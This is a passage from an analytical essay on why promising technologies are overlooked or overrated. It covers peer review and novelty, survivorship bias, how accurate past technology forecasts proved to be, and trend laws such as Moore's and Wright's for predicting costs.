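The Institute for Progress thinks this happened to mRNA vaccines, because the doubts rested more on theory and on comparisons with other approaches than on a decisive failure of mRNA itself. The failure of Merck's HIV vaccine also set back vaccines more similar to it. At the Dutch company Crucell, Jaap Goudsmit kept working on vaccines that used the same family of carrier viruses as Merck's, but his managers were so negative that he hid the results in notebooks with dull labels such as "Assay Validations". Johnson & Johnson, which later bought Crucell, used this approach for its COVID-19 vaccine.

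The institute sees a close parallel in neural networks, which also had well-known early disappointments. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not learn certain simple patterns. Networks with more layers can learn them, but many researchers took the result as evidence against neural networks in general.

For both neural networks and vaccines, an outsider could have asked why an earlier, related technology had failed and whether the new one shared its defect. The answer was easier to find for neural networks because the defect was mathematical. Immunologists were still debating what had gone wrong in Merck's vaccine trial years later.

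### Customers who don't want it

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued instead that successful companies miss new technologies because they listen carefully to their customers.

His main example was the disk drive. Around 1980 the established manufacturers sold 14-inch drives to makers of mainframe computers, who wanted capacities of 300 to 400 megabytes. New companies offered 8-inch drives that held only 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers had no use for these, but makers of smaller computers did. The capacity of the 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40% a year, faster than mainframe makers' needs, until they were good enough for mainframes too. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and eventually all of them left the business.

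If Christensen is right, a company can understand a technology perfectly well and still drop it, because its best customers say no.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in the *New Yorker* in 2014. She argued that Christensen had picked cases that suited him and had stopped following some of them too early. He had written that Seagate suffered because it was slow to adopt a smaller drive, but Seagate was the largest company in the industry the year his book came out. In 2007, Christensen had also used the theory to predict that the iPhone would not succeed.

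Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in 2015. They took 77 cases from Christensen's own books and asked 79 experts on those industries whether each case had the four features that the theory requires:

- established companies were steadily improving their products
- the products had become better than customers needed
- the companies were able to respond to the newcomer but didn't
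- they did badly as a result

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) had all four elements of Christensen's theory. That is very low for examples he chose himself, even allowing that experts may misremember old events and that a theory can be useful without fitting every detail. Christensen probably described something that happens sometimes, and his readers took it for a general law.

### Results that don't reach the people who need them

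Knowledgeable people sometimes pass over an early result because they haven't heard of it. The Institute for Progress partly blames Karikó and Weissman's personalities for the slow spread of their mRNA work. One colleague remembered Karikó as brilliant but off-putting, and Weissman avoided small talk.

Their field may have mattered more. They published in an immunology journal, and Warren, who needed the result, was working on stem cells. Baran's reports didn't reach ARPA's engineers for a similar reason.

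Some evidence suggests that this pattern is general. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied 1,056,936 research articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals with little in common. Only 11% of articles made any new combination. The researchers called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and they tracked citations for 14 years.

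Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the 1% most cited in their field and year than comparable articles with no new combinations. But they were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited in the first three years, and became more likely only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years. Novel articles also appeared in less prominent journals, and were more likely to be highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own.

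A 40% advantage is smaller than it sounds. If about 1% of ordinary articles become big hits, about 1.4% of highly novel ones do, so a reader who assumed that a highly novel article would not be a hit would be right almost 99% of the time.

### Do reviewers penalize novelty?

Grant reviewers judge ideas at a very early stage and leave written records. The most careful experiment is by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real competition at an American medical school for ideas about hormone-related diseases and received 150 short proposals. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

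Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Those whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Because the assignments were random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. They found little sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, since reviewers weren't especially hard on novel proposals in their own area.

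To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers counted how many pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel fifth of proposals received lower scores. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

This finding is weaker than the one about closeness. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so the researchers had to adjust for differences in the applicants' records, the topic and the presentation. They had the information to do this for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also couldn't rule out that the most novel proposals were worse, because they didn't follow what became of them.

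Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero tracked 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals accepted 62, and other journals published 757 of the rest. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the accepted papers had more citations on average, but that the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

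The journals' rejection of all 14 of the very best papers suggests that they were not good at spotting such papers, rather than that they were biased against them. More than 92% of the papers that were eventually published came from the rejected group, so even if the journals had picked their 62 papers at random, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. People often overstate the result by citing it as proof that reviewers miss breakthroughs. Some of the 14 may also have been too technical for journals that doctors read.

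Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that reviewers do better than this suggests. They studied 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. After adjusting for each applicant's publications, experience and institution, they found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents. So the reviewers knew something that wasn't in the applicant's CV. The relationship was stronger for the most successful papers, as Li and Agha estimated that the grants with worse scores produced about 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%.

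*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalysed only the better-scoring grants from the same period. Scores were still related to productivity, but they explained only about 1% of the variation in it. The two findings are compatible because scores can be informative on average across 100,000 grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, such as those Karikó and Weissman sent to the NIH.

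More recent studies of grants mostly support a penalty for novelty or risk:

- Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked at renewals of more than 100,000 NIH grants. They measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work. On all four, the NIH renewed riskier grants markedly less often, and the penalty was sharper for new investigators. Some of this may be fair, since risky projects fail more often and a panel deciding on a renewal can see the failures. An earlier account from Brookings (2023) lists first applications as a question still to be studied.
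- Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, studied the European Research Council, which the European Commission created to support high-risk research. Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win funding. A reply, Science|Business' *Novel ideas bold bets*, defends the council by pointing to successful projects such as a prototype quantum network, but successes can't show how many good applicants the council turned away.
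- *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) found the same pattern among all the applicants to a Swiss programme.

Journals may be more open to novelty than grant panels. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites a study of 49 journals in which more novel papers were more likely to be accepted, and editors favoured novel papers even when the reviewers' advice was similar. One plausible reason is that editors see finished results, while grant panels have to judge work that hasn't been done yet.

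A reviewer can be harsh without missing the point. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) used review files from *Nature Communications* and found that papers with more demanding reviews later had more impact. This fits the finding that the closest experts are the toughest, although demanding reviews may also have improved the papers.

Researchers disagree about how a penalty for novelty would arise. *Choose Your Moments* attributes it to averaging reviewers' scores. A novel proposal that gets 10, 3 and 3 averages 5.3 and loses to a safe one that gets three sixes, even though one reviewer thought the novel one was outstanding. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores without disagreeing about them more than about others. If that is typical, funders would have to do more than change how they combine scores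 to remove the penalty.

### The three cases compared

| Explanation | Internet | mRNA vaccines | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging present performance | Partly: computers were getting cheaper fast | Hardly: no steady trend | Yes |
| Missing complements | Yes: small computers, later browsers | Yes: safe delivery into cells | Yes: large datasets and fast chips |
| Failed relatives | No | Yes: DNA and HIV vaccines | Yes: earlier neural networks |
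| Uninterested customers | Yes: little demand for data services | Partly: vaccines earned little | No |
| Poor circulation | Partly: ARPA's team missed Baran's reports, but AT&T knew his ideas | Yes | Partly: the evidence was spread over several fields |
| Penalty for novelty | Unclear | Doubtful: journals called the 2005 paper incremental | No: neural networks seemed old-fashioned |

Only the missing-complements explanation fits all three cases well. Christensen's explanation fits AT&T but not deep learning. Most of the people who doubted deep learning were academics with no customers to please, and large companies such as Microsoft and Google were among the first to adopt it.

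Of these explanations, the penalty for novelty has the strongest statistical evidence but fits these cases least well. Reviewers complained that Karikó and Weissman's paper wasn't new enough, and machine learning researchers thought they had already seen what neural networks could do. Experts may pass over an idea that seems slightly dated as easily as one that seems strange.

Missing complements may seem a good explanation only because nearly every early technology lacks something, including those that fail. In 2008, DNA and mRNA vaccines both needed a better way into human cells, and lists of what they lacked would have looked much the same.

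## How many promising precursors, and how many early believers, turned out wrong?

People write histories of the internet, mRNA vaccines and deep learning because all three succeeded. Far fewer write about DNA vaccines, which many experts in the 1990s thought were more promising than mRNA vaccines. A reader who knows only the successes can learn what they had in common, such as years of neglect and a few stubborn advocates, but not whether the failures had these in common too.

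Studying only the technologies that succeeded is known as *selection on outcomes*, and it is a problem even for a historian who has avoided hindsight bias. Suppose nine in ten successful technologies had a small group of committed believers early on. That would help identify future successes if only one in ten failures had such a group, but not if nine in ten did. Finding out which is true requires studying the failures as well.

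### Technologies that stalled or came late

In the 1970s, many engineers expected bubble memory to replace the disk drive. Andrew Bobeck and his colleagues at Bell Labs had stored data as tiny magnetized spots in a thin film and used a magnetic field to move the spots past a reader. The memory had no moving parts and kept its data when the power was off. Texas Instruments, Rockwell, National Semiconductor and Intel invested in it, and Intel released a one-megabit chip in 1979. But disks and ordinary memory chips were improving faster. Three of the four companies dropped it in 1981 and Intel did the same later in the decade, though bubble memory survived for a while in equipment that had to withstand dust and vibration.

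High-temperature superconductors had even better-informed believers. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but until 1986 every known one worked only below about 23 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found a ceramic that worked at around 35 kelvin. Within months other researchers had reached 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in 1987, and President Reagan spoke at a conference on commercial uses. Journalists wrote about floating trains and power lines that lost no energy.

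High-temperature superconductivity, unlike cold fusion, was a real discovery. But the new materials were brittle, and a long wire made from them carried much less current than a small, perfect sample. Manufacturers needed about two decades to produce good wire in quantity. The wire still has only specialized uses, such as short power cables and the magnets of experimental fusion reactors.

AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970. It expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but only a few hundred customers signed up. For decades, people cited the videophone as proof that engineers don't understand what the public wants. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern recalls the usual explanation, that nobody wants to put on makeup before making a call. He describes watching his aunt use an iPhone in 2012 to talk face to face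 with her daughter half a continent away. He thinks the early videophones weren't good enough.

Virtual reality is harder to classify. According to Gwern, people foresaw it in the 1950s, long before computers or screens were good enough. In the 1980s and 1990s Jaron Lanier, whose company sold early headsets and gloves, was one of many who tried to make a consumer version, and the Japanese government paid for large research programmes. Lanier guesses that all this cost more, after inflation, than the $2.3 billion Facebook agreed to pay for the headset company Oculus in 2014. He blames the price of parts, especially sensors, displays and batteries, which no virtual reality laboratory could have fixed. Prices fell because manufacturers were making billions of smartphones.

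Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, says the parts were ready before anyone noticed. He thinks someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 a year later. But Facebook, now Meta, has since lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual and augmented reality, and most people still don't own a headset. Virtual reality is some seventy years old, and it is still unclear whether it is late or has failed.

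### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Gwern's main evidence is a book that the writer Stewart Brand published in the late 1980s about the Media Lab, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describing its projects and what its researchers expected to follow from them. Reading it about thirty years later, Gwern found their expectations "remarkably accurate". The researchers foresaw much of what the internet and smartphones brought into ordinary life. Yet hardly any of the people in the book became rich from these ideas, because they were a few years too early or too late and somebody else succeeded.

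Smartphones are Gwern's clearest example. The Media Lab's researchers saw how much a pocket-sized computer could change, and a company called General Magic had almost the same vision at about the same time. An observer he quotes expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" before they suddenly did. The main winners were Apple and Google, neither of which had been an obvious candidate.

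Gwern thinks that this gap is normal, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good idea is usually obvious to many people long before it is practical.
2. It becomes practical when some missing part gets good or cheap enough, and nobody can predict that date to within a few years.
3. The first company to succeed may take most of the market, so founders keep trying in case the moment has come.
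4. Most of them are too early and go bankrupt. One happens to start at the right time.
5. By the time everyone can see that the moment was right, it has passed.

Asking researchers whether a technology is premature doesn't help much, because they have little reason to tell funders to wait. Luckey says that no virtual reality researcher wants to publish a paper concluding that "we should just not have a job for 20 years".

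Even a correct forecast about a whole industry may not help an investor much. Gwern notes that there were 272 car companies in 1909. Three eventually dominated, and two of those later went bankrupt.

This argument has some weaknesses. Gwern gives an impression of the book but doesn't count how many of its predictions came true. The Media Lab also worked mostly on computers and screens, which improved unusually steadily for decades, so its researchers had an advantage over someone forecasting superconductors.

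The share of precursors that fail is also hard to estimate because some succeed only after a long delay. The videophone would have counted as a failure in 1995 but not in 2015.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose that 1 precursor in 1,000 becomes transformative. Suppose also that some early sign, such as a surprising result in a respected laboratory, appears in 80% of those cases and in 5% of the others. This would be a very good sign, with a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%). Among 100,000 precursors, the numbers would be:

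| | Transformative | Not transformative | Chance that one of these is transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All precursors | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Those with the sign | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Those with a second, independent sign of equal strength | 64 | about 250 | 20% |
| Those with a third | 51 | about 12 | 80% |

The sign makes success 16 times more likely, but an observer who announced a breakthrough every time it appeared would be wrong more than 98% of the time. This is because failures are so common that the 5% of them that show the sign still greatly outnumber the successes.

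The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The real figure depends on what counts as a precursor, since a list of every odd laboratory result would contain far more failures than a list of working prototypes. If 1 precursor in 100 became transformative, one sign would raise the chance to about 14% and two would raise it to 72%. If only 1 in 10,000 did, two signs would raise the chance to just 2.5%.

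The other assumption is that the signs are independent, meaning that among the failures, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have another. Real signs are rarely independent. An exciting result brings in funding, which produces more papers, which attract journalists and more funding. In 1987, someone assessing superconductors could have counted a Nobel Prize, a presidential speech and a rush of new research as three signs, but all three were reactions to the same discovery, and none was evidence of whether the ceramics would make good wire.

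Suppose that half of the failures with the first sign also have the second, because the first helped to cause it, and that 90% of the successes with the first sign also have the second. Then 72 successes and about 2,500 failures would have both signs. The chance of success with both signs would be 2.8%, hardly better than with one sign and far below 20%.

Signs of promise that agree are more useful when they could easily have disagreed. By 2011, deep networks in different laboratories, using different data, had recognized both speech and traffic signs well. These results weren't fully independent, because both groups used similar methods and the same kind of chip, but success in speech did not make traffic signs easier to recognize. By contrast, when four large companies invested in bubble memory, they relied largely on the same research and could see what their competitors were doing.

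### The believers' other forecasts

When thousands of people make predictions, some will be right about a long shot by luck, so an early believer's other forecasts matter too.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from the 1970s that artificial intelligence was held back mainly by a lack of computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer, and a $700 graphics card passed the mark in 2017, 13 years ahead of his date. (Whether 10 trillion is the right figure for a brain is a separate question.)

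Moravec's forecasts about robots were much less accurate. In 1999 he predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2010 the only common household robot was a small vacuum cleaner. He had decades of data on the price of computing, but no comparable data on how fast robots were learning to handle objects in a cluttered room.

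Geoffrey Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software had become very good at some kinds of scan, but radiologists do many other things, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures, and Hinton was an expert in the software rather than in their job.

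Robert Metcalfe founded a company to sell Ethernet when few offices had anything to connect, but he later made several wrong predictions in his own field. In 1993 he wrote that wireless computing would flop permanently. He also predicted in a column that the internet would collapse in 1996, and when it didn't, he blended a copy of the column with some liquid and ate it in front of an audience. In 1999 he wrote that the free operating system Linux would not survive competition from Windows 2000.

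Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, is often cited as a model early believer. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilárd read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way the idea might work. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent the following year.

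Rutherford had a good reason for his view. Physicists were then bombarding atoms with charged particles, which nearly always missed, so they put in far more energy than they got out. Szilárd saw that neutrons might avoid this problem, but he didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. By December 1938 he was so discouraged that he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium.

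Enrico Fermi, who had done some of the most important neutron experiments, still thought in early 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it might kill them. Fermi's estimate was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, and he acted on it by working with Szilárd on the first reactor, which ran in December 1942.

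All four believers judged what was physically or technically possible better than they judged when it would happen or what people would do with it. Szilárd's idea was brilliant, but he nearly gave it up, and hardly anyone would remember it if uranium had behaved differently. These believers are also famous, and stories about them survive because they are good stories, so a fair test has to score every prediction on a list, including the dull ones.

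### Scored records

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the oldest large study, compared half a century of American predictions with what had happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

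O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives Wise's results for 18 subjects. The share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. Housing and new materials had only about 20 forecasts each, so some of the difference between them may be chance.

The best-known list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as correct if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

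About 45 of the 100 passed. The highest-rated included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

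Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers what they meant. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or about 83%. They must have been more confident than that in the main list, rather than thinking only that most items had a good chance. If so, they were much more overconfident than ordinary people answering general knowledge questions, who are right about 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

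Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, scored forecasts on a larger scale for the US Defense Department. They extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted ten years ahead could be three years early or late.

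*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same project, tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only how far ahead the forecast looked and the method used to make it mattered. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate overall, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if not on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

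Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects including population, energy and technology. She was able to check 435, and about 35% were correct. The figure for technology alone was 37%. She left out 12 extreme cases before comparing the main methods:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% |
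| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or economic models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess (estimated) | – | 21% |

Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but the table doesn't support this for experts. She tested only whether each method did clearly worse than guessing. Experts passed because their result could have been bad luck, which doesn't show that they did better. Nearly all of their forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general.

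The lead for numerical trends is fragile too, because a single NASA report supplied half of the correct forecasts in that group. Without that report, the success rate falls to just under 40%, about the same as for models.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten years ahead, although Fye and colleagues had found that accuracy is lower for forecasts further ahead. One reason may be that the 30% rule lets a 30-year forecast be off by nine years in either direction.

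*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports by far the best results. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The five sources included a magazine article, a think tank's report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each prediction had come true, giving partial credit to some, and the average score was 76%. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%.

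The forecasters in that study were probably not twice as good as Mullins's. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, even if no army used it. By that rule, the Picturephone would count as a success. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" and dropped predictions too vague to judge. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they didn't look for important technologies that all five sources had missed.

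For people with no professional stake in forecasting, there is a study by Arb Research, a small consulting firm, of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that he commissioned it because the three were famous for entertaining readers and not for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and ignored their stories. It rated each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and also rated how far it had departed from conventional wisdom. These are the results for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

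| Writer | All predictions | Correct | Difficult predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 52 | 44% | 21 | 48% |
| Clarke | 277 | 47% | 24 | 58% |
| Heinlein | 60 | 32% | 17 | 6% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would still be no time travel.

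Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable for people who were mostly making casual guesses. He was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, so he had a reason to be generous, but he published the full lists for others to check. Scoring the predictions takes a lot of judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one article by Asimov. The model and Arb's human scorers gave the same score to only seven of the ten predictions both had picked out.

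Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that even a reliable score can be hard to interpret. Most old forecasts don't include probabilities, so a forecaster who was right 45% of the time could have been modest or wildly overconfident. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show whether a forecaster scored well just by predicting the obvious. Many forecasts are also too vague to judge clearly. In 1964, forecasters at RAND predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If this describes something like the internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

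A success rate of 40–50% also doesn't mean that these forecasters could pick out a transformative technology half the time. Most of their predictions were that something would exist, and most things that exist aren't transformative. They also chose which predictions to make, so the candidates on their lists were far more plausible than precursors in general.

### Investors with money at stake

Venture capitalists face a problem closer to that of recognizing a transformative technology early, because they see many young companies, can fund only a few, and lose money when they are wrong. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes a new company's chance of success as low and "unknowable until an investment is made". Most venture investments lose money, and a small number produce a large share of the profits.

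Kerr and colleagues obtained records from one successful venture firm whose partners had scored companies at the time they invested. The scores had almost no relationship with how well the companies eventually did. The partners still made good money overall, so some of their decisions were presumably good.

The evidence covers only companies that the firm had chosen to fund, so the partners may have been quite good at rejecting hopeless ones. But they couldn't pick out the most promising of the companies they funded, which an investor hoping to find the next Google has to do.

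Founders don't always recognize the potential of their own companies, either. Gwern recounts that Google's founders tried and failed to sell the company to several larger rivals early on. Google was then one of many search engines and had no profitable business. He thinks it could easily have collapsed before it copied a competitor's idea of advertising auctions, which made it rich.

### What the better forecasters have in common

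The strongest pattern in the scored records is that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than other forecasts. Albright's study, Kott and Perconti's, and Fye and colleagues' all found this. Progress in computing and information was unusually regular, so the people who forecast it weren't necessarily wiser than those who wrote about energy or medicine. Moravec used the same methods for computers and robots, and his forecasts about computers were much better.

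Forecasters seem to do better when they make narrower claims within a subject. Wise's forecasters were more accurate about technology than about its effects. Hinton would have done better to predict how accurately software would read a particular kind of scan, and to leave predictions about hospital staffing to someone who had studied it.

Personal habits probably matter too, though the best evidence comes from forecasts about politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. He found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves forecast more accurately than those who explained everything with one big theory. In later tournaments, his best forecasters tended to start from the base rate, give precise probabilities and revise them often in small steps. About an hour of training in such methods improved accuracy by roughly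 10%.

Szilárd and Hinton each held on to one big idea for years while most colleagues disagreed, which is close to the style of thinking that Tetlock found least accurate. This is a problem for anyone looking for early believers, because people like them may be the most likely to make a discovery but among the least reliable at estimating its chances.

Tetlock's results may also not apply to forecasts of technology decades ahead. Most questions in his later tournaments concerned events one to six months away. In his earlier work, experts became less accurate when forecasting three to five years ahead, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people often suggest. Nobody has yet run a tournament in which forecasters estimated the chances of hundreds of obscure prototypes and were scored twenty years later.

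## Can cost and performance trends reveal a technology before it matters?

Other technologies besides computers have improved at a steady rate, though most have improved more slowly. If a new technology is improving faster than an established one, an observer can estimate when the new one will catch up, even while it is still far behind.

### Catching up from 1%

Suppose a new technology performs 1% as well as the established one, and improves by 40% a year while the established one improves by 5%. The number of years it needs to catch up is:

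t = ln(G) / [ln(1 + r) − ln(1 + s)]

G is how many times better the established technology is (here 100), r is the newcomer's yearly improvement, s is the established technology's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses logarithms because improvements compound. Each year the newcomer's relative performance grows by a factor of 1.40/1.05, or about 1.33, so it catches up in 4.61 / 0.288, or about 16 years.

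| Year | Newcomer's performance relative to the established technology |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 12 | 32% |
| 16 | 100% |
| 20 | 315% |

Halfway through this period, the newcomer is still only a tenth as good, and most customers have no reason to buy it. It takes nearly 14 years to become half as good, then less than two and a half more to catch up.

The time to catch up depends heavily on the newcomer's growth rate. If it improves by 50% a year, it catches up in about 13 years; at 30% it takes about 22, and at 10% it takes 99. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% adds only eight years to the original 16. An observer therefore needs only a rough idea of the gap but a good estimate of the rate, which is hard to get from the first few years of a technology's life. If the established technology improves faster, the newcomer never catches up, which is roughly what happened to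 bubble memory.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more generally, for the idea that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = C × e^(−kt)

C is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the rate of decline. If k is 0.10, the cost falls by nearly 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

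*Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how quickly the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. This pattern is also called a *learning curve*.

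The two laws suggest different policies. If Moore's law is correct, costs fall with time and a government might as well wait. If Wright's law is correct, the government can lower costs sooner by buying the product.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate k, both laws give exactly the same curve, with Wright's exponent w = k/g. For example, a cost that falls at a rate of 0.10 while production grows at 0.31 fits Wright's law with w = 0.32. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, which ranged from transistors to beer.

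Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by *hindcasting*, which means fitting each formula to the data available up to some past year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law predicted best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. One formula that combined the two laws fitted the earlier data well but predicted the later data badly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

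The choice therefore hardly matters for forecasting, except that anyone using Wright's law must also forecast production. The best evidence on causes may come from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with falling costs. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products from that period in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds more widely, buying a technology early lowers its cost, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest.

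### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much confidence a forecast of this kind deserves. They assumed that each year's change in cost is an average decline plus a random shock, and that later shocks don't cancel out earlier ones. The expected squared error is then:

E = [(m − 1) / (m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost τ years ahead from m past yearly changes. They measure errors in the logarithm of cost and scale them by the size of a typical yearly shock. The expected squared error grows with the forecast horizon as τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from new shocks accumulating, and the second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. The typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead with five years of data, and about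 3.6 times with 33 years.

They checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts. However, the squared errors were around twice as large, because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another. These are some of the average rates in their data:

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---|
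| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Hard disks | −44% |
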